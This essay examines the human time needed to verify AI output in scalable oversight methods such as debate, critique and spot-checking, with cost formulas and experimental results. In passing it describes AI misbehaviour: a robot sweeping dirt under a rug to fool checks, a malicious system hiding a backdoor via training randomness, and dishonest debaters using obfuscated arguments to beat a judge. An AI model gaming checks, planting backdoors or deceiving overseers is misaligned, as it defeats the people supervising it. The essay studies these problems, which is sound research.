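# Hidden human verification labour in scalable oversight

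## What scalable oversight is meant to save

Scalable oversight is a family of methods that use AI to help people supervise AI work they could not check alone or could not afford to check. Researchers first proposed them for training AI models, where people have to judge which outputs are good. The same difficulty has since spread to ordinary work, most visibly to software, where AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) write code much faster than people can read it.

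A large case came up in May 2026. Bun is a toolkit for building and running JavaScript programs, and Anthropic, the AI company behind the model Claude, bought it in December 2025. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) its founder, Jarred Sumner, describes using a pre-release Claude model to move the codebase from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust. The result was a pull request, a proposed change to a body of code that someone reviews before it joins the main version. heise's *AI Porting* puts its size at 2,188 files and a million rewritten lines. By hand, a small team would have needed a full year, on Sumner's estimate in The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*

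Someone had to decide whether to accept the rewrite. A reviewer reading 500 lines an hour would need 2,000 hours for a million lines, about a working year, which would use up much of the time the AI had saved. Sumner, quoted in Willison (2026), says he spent most of eleven days watching the process, reading outputs by hand for bugs and prompting Claude to correct the loop that produced them. To be confident enough to merge, he relied heavily on a test suite with a million assertions, each a condition that the running program must meet. The suite existed before the rewrite began, so the eleven days don't include the work that went into it.

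### Why human feedback runs short

Developers train chatbots partly on human judgement. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a person sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers collect many such choices and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model then scores new answers in a person's place, and developers train the chatbot to give answers that score well.

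People can compare short answers quickly. InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, needed about 50,000 human comparisons and 300,000 training episodes. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI at the time, wrote in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that people could have labelled every episode by hand. At two minutes each, 50,000 comparisons take about 1,700 hours. If each comparison required three hours studying a research paper, 50,000 would take 150,000 hours, or about 75 working years.

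Tired or hurried raters also make mistakes. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists lapses of attention, time pressure and lack of interest in the task as causes. It adds that different raters' mistakes can be correlated, in which case hiring more raters doesn't average the errors away. Some knowledge workers had begun to pass their work to chatbots, which defeats the purpose of asking a human.

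Dario Amodei and colleagues described the problem of "scalable oversight" in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). Their example is a robot that cleans an office. Ideally, its training would reward whatever a user would approve of after examining the office in detail for a few hours. Nobody can spend that long on every training example, so the developer relies on quicker checks, such as whether the user looks happy or whether there is visible dirt on the floor. A robot that sweeps the mess under the rug does well on both. The paper proposes making better use of a "limited oversight budget" by combining a few thorough evaluations with many quick ones and learning when the quick ones can stand in for the thorough ones. As a first experiment, it suggests giving a learning system its reward on a random 10% of episodes and seeing whether the system learns nearly as fast as it does when rewarded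 on every episode.

Researchers have since proposed several ways to make limited human checking time go further. In debate, AI systems argue for and against a claim in front of a human judge. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the judge as assessing the arguments rather than working through the underlying task. Recursive reward modelling gives the human evaluator AI assistants that handle parts of the evaluation. Each assistant has an easier job than the system under evaluation, so people can judge the assistant's work in turn, if necessary with the help of further assistants. AI-written critique is simpler. A model points out faults in an output, and a person decides whether they are real. Researchers hope that confirming a fault takes less time than finding it. In spot-checking, people examine a sample of the outputs, chosen at random or from where they expect trouble, and have to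 infer the quality of the rest.

### Two aims under one name

These proposals have two aims that writers often conflate. One is to judge work that no person could judge unaided, even with unlimited time. The other is to judge work that a person could judge well enough, but only with far more time than anyone will pay for.

The cleaning robot belongs to the second aim, because the user can tell whether an office is clean but has other things to do. Later definitions moved towards the first aim. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, present the 2016 wording alongside a 2022 definition by Bowman and colleagues, which concerns systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites the 2016 paper for the term, but its definition mentions only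 capability, not time or cost. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) keeps both aims, listing the high cost of frequent human evaluation and the difficulty of evaluating complex behaviour as separate challenges. *READY or Not* (2026), which deals with AI agents in companies, traces the idea of supervision as a costly resource with a budget to this literature.

Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has argued that the second aim is more central. He considers an AI whose actions people could each understand if they investigated for long enough, but which takes too many actions for them to do this every time. Whoever runs the system therefore has to set an oversight budget, the amount of human labour to spend on each action, which determines how subtle a problem the overseers can catch. If ten reviewers each have six hours a day for review and the agents submit 1,000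 changes a day, the reviewers have 3.6 minutes per change. A flaw that any of them could find in an hour will get through.

Oversight requires only a modest understanding of the work. A reviewer of a pull request needs to know how good the submitted solution is and whether it does harm, for instance by opening a security hole, but does not need to know the best possible solution. On this view, an oversight method succeeds if it lets people judge better in the same time, or equally well in less. Delay matters separately from reviewing time, because an agent that waits two days for approval of a risky step loses those two days even if the review takes ten minutes.

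Shlegeris grants that the two aims merge in extreme cases. If an action is so subtle that overseeing it would use up a project's whole budget, it makes no practical difference whether people could never judge it or just can't afford to. But he expects much of the risk to come from early powerful systems that are not far ahead of people, and he finds it implausible that a dangerous action by one of these would go unnoticed if the entire budget were spent examining it. This part of his argument weakens as models pull further ahead, though the part about volume has grown stronger.

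Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, and that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but they are a fairly good measure of review work because reviewers have to read them. The company expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up. Bodkin and colleagues go further, arguing that volume alone threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts could not follow.

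They also know of no documented case in which a leading AI company uses scalable oversight protocols in production. That may be too strict, since an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code before they merge, which is effectively AI-written critique. For debate and recursive reward modelling, though, the evidence on human effort comes largely from experiments.

### Is checking easier than producing?

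Scalable oversight rests on the assumption that evaluating a piece of work takes less effort than producing it. Otherwise, people might as well do the work themselves.

Sudoku fits the assumption especially well. Solving one can mean trying and discarding many candidates. To check a finished grid, a person confirms that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9. This takes a few minutes and no skill, and it leaves no doubt about whether the solution is correct.

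Leike argues that most intellectual work, including research on AI alignment, is easier to evaluate than to produce. His best evidence in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference that once sent the same papers to two separate committees. Writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours by his estimate, while reviewing it takes twelve (four reviews of three hours each). Yet the committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject.

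The two committees agreed on 77% of the papers, but they would have agreed on 62.5% if each had accepted a quarter at random, because both would have rejected most of them. The reviews clearly carried information, but less than the raw figure suggests. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees were right, since two committees with twelve hours each can miss the same mistake. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that people can sort research by apparent quality with about a hundredth of the labour needed to produce it.

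A long research report is harder to check. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), AI researcher Jason Wei acknowledges that following someone else's data-processing code can take as long as writing it, and that fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing the essay. Tracing 200 factual statements in a report to their sources, at five minutes each, would take nearly 17 hours, and the checker still wouldn't know what the report left out.

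Wei also points out that people can make checking easier by preparing for it. Anyone with an answer key can mark a competition problem, and a programmer with good test cases can check a solution without reading it line by line. In the same way, Bun's test suite made it possible to review a million lines of code. People have to do this preparation before any output is checked.

"Easier than producing" made sense as a comparison between the hours people spend writing a paper and the hours they spend reviewing it. When an AI does the writing, the human writing time nearly disappears. Twelve hours of review is little next to 1,000 hours of human writing, but it is almost all the human time spent on a paper that a machine wrote overnight.

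John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, doubts that practical checks find the faults that matter. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he disputes that verification is generally easy, a view he attributes to Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2016 paper. He writes that in-depth research on any object in his house, such as a keyboard or a refrigerator, will usually show that it is worse than it should be in some way the buyer never thought to look at. Because buyers don't notice the fault, manufacturers have no reason to fix it. He expects alignment research that people delegate to AI to go wrong in the same way, because the people delegating it don't know what to pay attention to.

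Commenters on the post objected that he was addressing a different claim. Leike's principle says that checking takes less work than producing, which can be true even where checking is hard. A buyer who spends a fortune investigating a refrigerator will find something to improve, but the question is how much a sensible buyer should spend. A reply in the discussion under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* sharpens the criticism, arguing that one property that is both essential to safety and hard to verify is enough to block the delegation of alignment work, however easy the rest is to check.

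Leike accepts part of this. He warns that work built to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than honest work, giving the example of a malicious system that plants a backdoor in a model just by controlling the random numbers used in training. An evaluator who doesn't know this is possible would pass the code. He adds that if reviewers can't safely run a suspicious program, rewriting it from scratch might be easier than finding what is hidden in it. Evaluation would then save no labour in the cases where oversight matters most.

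Leike and Wentworth may well both be right: checking takes far less effort than producing, and low-effort checks miss important things. In that case a fall in human hours proves little by itself, because anyone can save hours by checking badly. A fair comparison holds quality fixed and counts all the verification labour, which is the human time spent deciding whether AI work is acceptable, including preparation and the repair of what fails. For Bun, that means counting the time spent building the test suite and fixing whatever it let through, as well as Sumner's eleven days. The comparison should show whether, at equal quality, total human effort falls or just moves from reading the work to judging arguments, preparing feedback, checking critiques, choosing samples and writing specifications.

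## How to count human checking hours

To count the verification labour for a batch of AI outputs, add up the minutes people spend on preparation, checks and repairs:

H = F + N·s·(a + p·r)

If people instead check every output without AI help, they need N·(v + p·r) minutes. The table defines the symbols and gives made-up values for a company that uses an AI system to write 1,000 reports.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
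|---|---|---|
| H | total human effort, in minutes | to be found |
| F | preparation, such as labelling examples or writing rubrics (lists of grading criteria) | 3,000 minutes |
| N | number of outputs | 1,000 |
| s | share of outputs that a person checks | 1 (all of them) |
| a | minutes per check with AI help | 18 |
| v | minutes per check without AI help | 30 |
| p | share of checked outputs that the checker sends back | 0.2 |
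| r | minutes of human work to repair one output | 40 |

Without AI help, each report takes 30 minutes to check and an average of 8 minutes to repair, since a fifth of the reports need 40 minutes of repairs. For 1,000 reports, that makes 38,000 minutes, or 633 hours. With AI help, checks and repairs take 26,000 minutes and preparation adds 3,000, for a total of 483 hours. The company saves only 24% of its hours, although each check is 40% shorter, because repairs take as long as before and preparation uses up a quarter of the time saved on checks.

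Preparation takes a fixed amount of time, so it saves time overall only if people check enough outputs. If they check everything, the repair terms cancel and the break-even number is N = F / (v − a), here 3,000 / 12 = 250 reports. If AI help saved only three minutes per check, the company would need 1,000 reports to break even. It has to break even again each time people redo the preparation, for instance because a new model makes mistakes that the old rubric doesn't cover. If that happened every 200 reports, the preparation would take more time than the AI help saved.

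### Equal quality

The two totals are comparable only if both methods miss faults at the same rate, because H has no term for missed faults.

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts who receive the same AI draft of a one-page brief, which would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks the draft against company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and passes it on after six minutes. The second analyst spends 28 minutes less, but someone else will have to deal with the wrong figures.

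Where miss rates do differ, Lijo divides the minutes saved per task by the increase in the share of faulty outputs. The result is the number of minutes a missed fault would have to take later to cancel the saving. In the report example, AI help saves nine minutes per report. If it also let through three more faulty reports per hundred, it would save time overall only if a missed fault took less than 9 / 0.03 = 300 minutes to deal with later.

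Counting checking time changes how some published savings look. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, consultants worked on a task chosen because the AI handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time. Lijo calculates that the AI was worth using only if someone could catch and undo a wrong answer in under 47 minutes, which is not much longer than the whole task took without AI.

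Better models don't necessarily fix this. Lijo models a checker who weighs minutes of checking against the later harm from missed faults, and whose chance of finding a fault rises quickly at first and then levels off. If finding a fault takes five minutes on average, a tenfold fall in the model's error rate saves only about 11.5 minutes of checking. The share of outputs that go out with an undetected fault stays the same, because the checker responds to a better model by checking less. Further improvement reduces that share only once errors are so rare that checking is no longer worthwhile. The exact figures depend on the assumed detection curve, but whatever the curve, someone who trusts the model too much will never check more, or miss less, than someone who judges its error rate correctly.

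### More outputs mean more checking

So far N has stayed at 1,000, but a company that can produce reports cheaply will probably order more of them. If it orders 3,000, assisted checking takes 3,000 + 3,000 × 26 = 81,000 minutes, or 1,350 hours. That is more than twice the 633 hours it spent checking 1,000 reports without AI help. The assistance still saves time, since checking 3,000 reports without it would have taken 1,900 hours, or 38 minutes per report instead of 27. Total hours rise because there are more reports to check, which is called the volume effect. In this example, any growth in volume above about 35% wipes out the saving in total hours.

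If the company refuses to pay for the extra hours and keeps the budget at 633 hours, 35,000 minutes remain after preparation, enough to check 1,346 reports, or about 45% of the total. If the company picks these at random and every report that a checker sends back really is faulty, about 330 of the 1,654 unchecked reports go out with faults. Reviewers can catch more of the faulty reports if they know where faults are likely. Records of code review can help to show how much N rises in practice.

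*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) argues that human effort generally grows in proportion to the size of the task. Liang divides this effort into specifying what is wanted, verifying the result, correcting errors and breaking the task into pieces. In Liang's model, better AI reduces the human effort per unit of work, but doubling the work still doubles the effort until the AI can do the whole task alone. Liang concedes that this proportional growth follows more or less directly from the model's assumptions.

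Human checking effort per unit of output can fall a long way as agents become more reliable. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. To keep every unchecked stretch at least 80% reliable, a person has to check its work every 22 steps. At 99.9% per step, Liang's formula gives a check every 223 steps, about a tenth of the work. Where a machine can do the checking, as with tests or formal proofs, human verification need not grow with the output.

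A company can also check less often by joining tasks together. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model firms that let AI carry out several steps in a row and have a person verify only the last. The time spent checking a chain then stays the same however many steps it has. A data scientist might let AI run an analysis and draft a report on it, then check just the report. But a longer chain is more likely to fail somewhere.

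Suppose the company chains its reports in groups of three, each building on the one before, and people check only the third. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, the whole chain succeeds 51% of the time. One 18-minute check replaces three, but 49% of the chains now need repair. If repairing a failed chain still takes 40 minutes, each group takes about 38 minutes of human time on average instead of 78. If people have to redo all three reports, at 40 minutes each, the average is 77 minutes and almost no time is saved. Demirer and colleagues also assume that the final check takes the same effort however long the chain is. That seems optimistic if quality is to stay the same, since a mistake in the data can be hard to see in a well-written report.

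### The limit on total speed-up

When AI speeds up one stage of a process, the other stages limit the total gain. Under Amdahl's law, from computer design, if a stage takes a fraction f of the total time and becomes k times as fast, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k) times as fast. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) gives an example from chip design. If writing a design takes 20% of the time and AI does it 20 times as fast, the whole process becomes 1.235 times as fast, and even instant writing would raise that only to 1.25.

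Suppose a person needed 90 minutes to write each of the company's reports, on top of the 38 minutes of unaided checking and repair. Writing would then be 70% of the work, so the gains would be larger. But an AI that wrote 20 times faster would make the whole process only 3.0 times faster, and instant writing would make it 3.4 times faster. Further gains would require shorter checking. With assisted checking at 29 minutes per report, including preparation, instant writing would make the process 4.4 times faster.

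In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) make a similar calculation for OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations. They assume that an expert asks a model for a piece of work, reviews it, and does the task from scratch if the result isn't good enough. A task takes the expert 404 minutes on average, and a review takes 109. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, produced its version about 90 times faster than the expert, but graders preferred the model's version only 39% of the time. After reviewing everything and redoing the other 61%, the expert is 1.12 times as fast as when working alone. If the expert instead keeps asking for new versions until one is good enough, the figure is 1.39. With the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of comparisons, experts who tried the model once would have been slower than working alone.

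Assuming that 61% of the tasks must be redone is pessimistic, because work can be usable without beating an expert's. When other experts rated a set of GPT-5's losing entries, about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If only that share of the losing entries needed redoing, the speed-up would be about 2.2. Models have improved a lot since then, but Lijo calculates that even a perfect model working at GPT-5's speed would give a speed-up of at most 3.6 in this workflow, because the expert would still spend 109 minutes on review. The 109 minutes is a proxy, taken from the time graders needed to compare finished work.

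### Effort and elapsed time

H measures review effort, the minutes of attention people spend. Elapsed review time, from submission to approval, may be mostly waiting. A team can reduce one without the other. For example, if people check early sections while the AI writes later ones, the work finishes sooner but takes just as much effort to review.

How long a report waits depends on whether reviewers can keep up. Four people who each review for 30 hours a week can check and repair about 277 of the company's reports, at 26 minutes each. The queue stays short if 250 arrive per week, but if 300 arrive, it grows by about 23 a week. After ten weeks of that, a new report waits more than four working days, though it still takes 26 minutes to check and repair. A fifth reviewer would clear the queue without changing the time spent on each report.

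*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) measured working time separately from elapsed time. A single reviewer spent 1,176 active minutes deciding which of 1,131 records to include in a literature review. A team that divided the records spent 1,628 minutes in total, although people working in parallel can finish sooner than one person. When GPT-5.4 screened the records in twelve batches, it ran for about 75 minutes, and the user spent an estimated 12 to 24 minutes operating it. Counting the running time as human effort would therefore overstate the user's work at least threefold. However, the user had to return to the task repeatedly, and the estimate doesn't include time spent checking the model's selections.

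### What studies leave out

Studies of time saved with AI often omit parts of H. Preparation is easy to miss because it happens before the measurement begins. Experts wrote the GDPval tasks with full instructions, and each task went through an average of five human reviews, but the speed-up calculation leaves out this work. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers gave it shorter prompts with less context. In an ordinary office, someone would have to supply that context.

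Someone else often does the repair and senior review. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) reports that AI agents completed audit documents in a median of seven to twelve minutes, compared with an estimated two to twelve hours by hand. The estimates exclude senior review and corrective rework, so *FinancialAuditBench* acknowledges that they don't establish an equivalent saving in practice. METR, a research organisation, recorded some repair time in its early-2025 study of experienced software developers. In Lijo's reanalysis, developers spent 14.9 minutes per task on fixes after review when they could use AI and 9.7 minutes when they couldn't, though the difference was not statistically significant.

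False alarms add to the time per check, because a person has to examine a reported fault to know whether it is real. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of error checks in the US food assistance programme, assumes that each AI flag takes five minutes to examine, whether true or false. It compares review guided by risk categories alone with review guided by both risk categories and AI flags. The approach without AI costs a median of 8.0 times as much as the combined one if each flag takes 2.5 minutes to examine, and 4.2 times as much if each takes ten minutes.

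Interruptions are harder to count. Someone who checks on an agent every few minutes may get little else done, even if each check is brief. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) comes closer to a full count than most papers because its times for experts working with AI include setup, monitoring, review, correction and waiting for the AI. By that measure, some tasks take longer with AI than without it.

Small omissions can reverse a result. In the report example, nine uncounted minutes per report would cancel the entire 150-hour saving, whether those minutes were spent on false alarms, interruptions or a colleague's corrections.

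### Verification as the scarce input

Some economists now treat human checking as the main limit on what AI can contribute. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) compare the costs of automating and verifying each task. The cost to automate falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify depends on the checker's wage and experience and on how long a mistake takes to show up, which ranges from milliseconds for a compiler error to years for a bad venture investment. A firm automates a task when a machine costs less than a worker, but it can afford to verify the result only if verification costs less than the most it would pay for assurance.

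At $60 an hour, AI help cuts the cost of checking and repairing one of the company's reports from $38 to $26, excluding preparation. If assurance is worth only $20 to the company, it will still send the report out unchecked. Catalini and colleagues expect many firms to reason this way, because they keep the gains from unchecked AI work while others bear part of the damage. Hiring better checkers may not help, since an expert who works twice as fast for three times the wage costs 50% more per report. The supply of experts may also shrink, because people learn to check work partly by doing the routine tasks that AI takes over. Using one AI to verify another looks cheaper, but both may miss the same errors.

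Their model doesn't estimate how large these effects are. Its cost to verify is broader than H, because it rises with the time a firm remains exposed to an undetected mistake, even if the check takes minutes. The prediction that AI's abilities will grow faster than the ability to verify its work depends on checking tools improving more slowly than the AI they check. *NOVA* (2026) makes a narrower claim about AI systems that search for new knowledge: when verifying a candidate costs much more than generating it, the rate of discovery depends mainly on how many candidates the system can verify.

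Scientists report something similar in *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 637 researchers in the US and UK. About 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, and about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research. Respondents who reported a net saving from AI put it at just under seven hours a week on average, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 46% of those who save time use more than a quarter of it to check AI outputs. For someone who saves seven hours, that is more than an hour and three-quarters a week.

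These are self-reports, and people judge their own savings badly. The developers in METR's study misjudged their speed-up by about 40 percentage points. The survey also recruited through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Usage logs don't depend on people's estimates, but they miss checks made outside the chat. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found that academic scientists using ChatGPT asked it to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when the request needed more expertise.

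A longer backlog also doesn't mean that good ideas are going to waste. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu says the study didn't assess the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects many are worth testing. Testing also varies by field. A mathematician checks a proof, while a biologist may have to run a laboratory experiment, which needs equipment, materials and weeks of waiting as well as human attention. AI help with judging results would shorten only part of that process.

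## Debate and the work of the human judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that a person who couldn't answer a question alone could still judge an argument about it between two AI systems, since each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes. If so, developers could train AI systems to win debates, and winning would require honesty.

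With a human judge, a debate usually goes as follows:

1. People choose a question and two candidate answers. For an experiment, they need questions whose answers they know and the judge doesn't, and these take time to find.
2. Each AI system receives one answer to defend. People write the instructions once and reuse them.
3. The debaters write opening statements and reply to each other for a few rounds. This takes no human time unless the judge may ask questions between rounds, in which case the judge has to read, write and wait.
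4. The judge reads the arguments and checks the evidence.
5. The judge picks an answer, often with a confidence level and a written explanation.
6. Developers reward the winning debater. Every so often, someone has to check that the judges are deciding correctly.

Reading and deciding take up most of the human time in any one debate. Finding questions, training judges and checking their verdicts are easier to overlook.

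### Why the judge can check a single step

Suppose an AI system, Alice, claims that a company's 1,024 travel invoices total $940,000, which is within the budget of $950,000. A second system, Bob, disagrees. A person who spent a minute on each invoice would need about 17 hours to find out who is right.

In a debate, Alice splits the invoices into two halves and states a total for each. Bob picks the half whose total he thinks is wrong. Alice splits that half in two, Bob picks again, and after ten splits they are down to one invoice.

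| Split | Alice's claim | Her two parts | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 invoices come to $940,000 | $450,000 + $490,000 | $490,000 |
| 2 | 512 invoices come to $490,000 | $260,000 + $230,000 | $260,000 |
| 3 | 256 invoices come to $260,000 | $120,000 + $140,000 | $140,000 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 10 | 2 invoices come to $1,900 | $700 + $1,200 | $1,200 |

The judge opens the last invoice and finds that it is for $12,000. Alice dropped a zero, the true total is $950,800, and Bob wins.

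The judge can ignore the other 1,023 invoices. If a total is wrong but its two parts add up to it, at least one of the parts must be wrong too, so Bob can follow the error down to a single invoice. If all of Alice's figures are right, whichever invoice Bob ends on will match her claim. The judge only has to confirm that each pair of parts adds up to its total, which a program can do, and read one invoice.

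Debate still requires reading all the invoices, but the AI systems do it. The method also relies on a person being able to settle the last question without looking at anything else. That is easy if the question is the amount on an invoice, but if Alice and Bob disagree about whether a trip was a legitimate business expense, the judge may need an hour with the company's travel policy, and another judge may decide differently.

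### What the theorems count

Irving, Christiano and Amodei supported their proposal with a result from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who hears only one side can settle the problems in NP, where a correct "yes" comes with a short proof, such as a completed sudoku grid. Researchers believe PSPACE is far larger than NP.

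Perfect play may require unlimited computing power, which no real debater has. In *Scalable AI safety via doubly-efficient debate* (2023), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed debates in which the honest side needs only a feasible amount of computation. One debater works through a long computation that calls for human judgement at some steps, the other challenges one step, and a person answers a question about that step alone. The number of questions a person must answer per debate can then stay constant however long the computation is.

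The result holds only if someone already knows how to break the problem into steps that people can judge, and if the honest debater can carry out the whole computation. Where people's answers vary, the final outcome must also not depend too heavily on small errors in estimating how they would answer. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) more cautiously describes this kind of debate as one in which the number of questions put to people grows more slowly than the computation.

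The number of human answers needed can be large even when it is constant. In the version for uncertain answers, Alice states how likely each outcome is, and the judge settles a dispute by collecting several independent human answers to the same question. Estimating a probability to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence takes up to 96 answers. At three minutes per answer, one disputed step can take nearly five hours.

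Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count the bits a judge has to read. In their protocol, Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation, and Bob points to one that doesn't follow from its inputs. Identifying one step among a million takes 20 bits, because 20 yes-or-no choices distinguish just over a million possibilities. The judge then reads three more bits, for the step's result and its two inputs. Doubling the length of the computation adds only one bit.

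They also prove that a judge can't do much better than this. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge must read about 20 bits, and letting the judge make random choices saves at most a few bits. These results assume debaters have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models scale the same way, and how questions about human values would change the number of bits the judge must read.

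None of these results is about how long the human judge takes. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), which also looks for protocols with few human queries, models human judgement as an oracle that returns 0 or 1 for any question. Asking whether a digit is a 7 and asking whether an experiment was sound each count as one query, though a person might answer the first in two seconds and need two days for the second.

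### When neither debater can find the flaw

A human judge can't always locate the flaw in an argument. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran debates between people at OpenAI, largely on physics questions with counterintuitive answers. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes how a dishonest debater could make a long argument from many small pieces. Both debaters knew the argument was wrong, but neither could confidently say where. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

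Suppose Alice makes an argument with 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and Bob has no idea which. If he challenges a step at random, he has a 99% chance of picking a sound one, in which case the judge will side with Alice. The judge could check every step instead, but at ten minutes each that would take nearly 17 hours, and the debate would have saved no human work. The judge also cannot reject arguments for being long, because many long arguments are sound.

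Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras responded in 2025 with *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each smaller claim and doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice then has to pick one of his estimates and argue that it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach a question that a person can answer.

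In the 100-step example, Bob can give every step a probability of 99%. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so she can't show that any particular estimate is wrong. But the estimates no longer support her conclusion, because if the steps are independent, the chance that all 100 hold is only 37%. Bob can now win without having to find the flaw, which might be impossible, and he needs only about as much computing power as Alice.

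Bob can do the same to a sound argument. If all 100 steps are true and he rates each at 99%, the conclusion again looks unlikely, and Alice will struggle to convince a judge that 99% should have been 100%. The guarantee therefore covers only stable arguments, whose conclusions hold despite small errors in the estimates. An argument that rests on several separate lines of evidence may be stable, but a long chain of steps that must all be true probably isn't. It is unclear how many hard questions have stable arguments for their answers.

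### From one debate to a training run

The total time spent on verdicts in a training run is the number of debates, times the human questions per debate, times the minutes per question. The theorems limit only the number of questions per debate.

Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained InstructGPT for 256,000 episodes. The table rounds this up to 300,000 and shows how much human time the training would have taken if each episode had been a debate, assuming a working year of 2,000 hours.

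| Human work per debate | Total hours | Working years |
|---|---|---|
| One person answers one question in a minute | 5,000 | 2.5 |
| One person reads and judges the debate in nine minutes | 45,000 | 22.5 |
| 96 people answer one question in a minute each | 480,000 | 240 |

Judging a short debate realistically takes about nine minutes. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports 6,476 human judgements and more than 1,000 hours of judging time. If the two totals cover the same work, each judgement took more than nine minutes on average. The transcripts ran to no more than 900 words, which most people can read in about four minutes. The judges spent the rest of the time thinking, writing an explanation and, in some versions, asking questions.

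Even if a person has to answer only one question per debate, people can't keep up with a large training run unless that question is very quick to answer. Developers can have people judge only some of the debates, or train a model to replace the human judges.

### Experiments with human judges

In early experiments in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave judges 90 seconds with a passage and a debate of one or two turns about it. The debates did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy.

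Michael and colleagues ran longer debates in 2023, in which the judge could see only the parts of the text that the debaters quoted. The questions were about science fiction stories of about 27,700 characters, or roughly 5,000 words. Nineteen people took part, twelve of them undergraduates from New York University's debate team. The debaters could read the story and quote short extracts, which the software confirmed as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to end the debate.

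Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates, compared with 74% of sessions in which a single adviser argued for an answer that had a 50% chance of being right. Debates averaged about 1,000 words and were 68% as long as the sessions with an adviser. By the end of a debate, the judge had seen only about 3.5% of the story.

At a typical speed, the story takes about 20 minutes to read and the session four or five, although taking part in a session takes longer than reading it afterwards. But the two methods aren't equally accurate. Michael and colleagues estimate that a perfect judge would have scored about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had a wrong answer marked as correct. The debates also took a lot of human work, because students had to read the story and then write the arguments.

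Debate had no advantage when GPT-4 argued. Judges were right 78% of the time with two GPT-4 debaters and 80% with a single GPT-4 adviser. GPT-4 was poor at choosing evidence, and about a third of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. It was also bad at lying, so as an adviser it was less likely than usual to mislead the judge.

To discourage long debates, the researchers took a small amount off the judge's score for each extra round. But judges stopped too early. A quarter of the wrong verdicts in debates came after only one round, and another 8% came immediately after the judge had switched sides, before the other debater could answer. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges stopped early because another round takes time and effort, which the penalty didn't account for. In 38% of wrong verdicts, the judge had missed a clear argument by the honest debater. A tired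 or busy judge would probably stop too early and miss arguments more often.

Khan and colleagues used similar stories but had language models write all the arguments, choosing the most persuasive of up to 16 drafts each time. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with a single adviser and 60% with neither. As the models became more persuasive, judges became more accurate with debate and less accurate with a single adviser. *Confirmation bias* (2025) attributes the decline with a single adviser to judges agreeing more often as the adviser became stronger.

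This comes closer to saving time at equal quality. People who could read the whole story scored about 89% on a somewhat harder set of questions, so they would probably have done a little better than the debate judges. Reading would have taken them about 20 minutes, compared with nine minutes for a debate. However, someone who has read a story can answer several questions about it. With three questions per story, reading takes about seven minutes per question, and most of the advantage disappears. Debate should save the most time when the source is very long and people have only one question about it.

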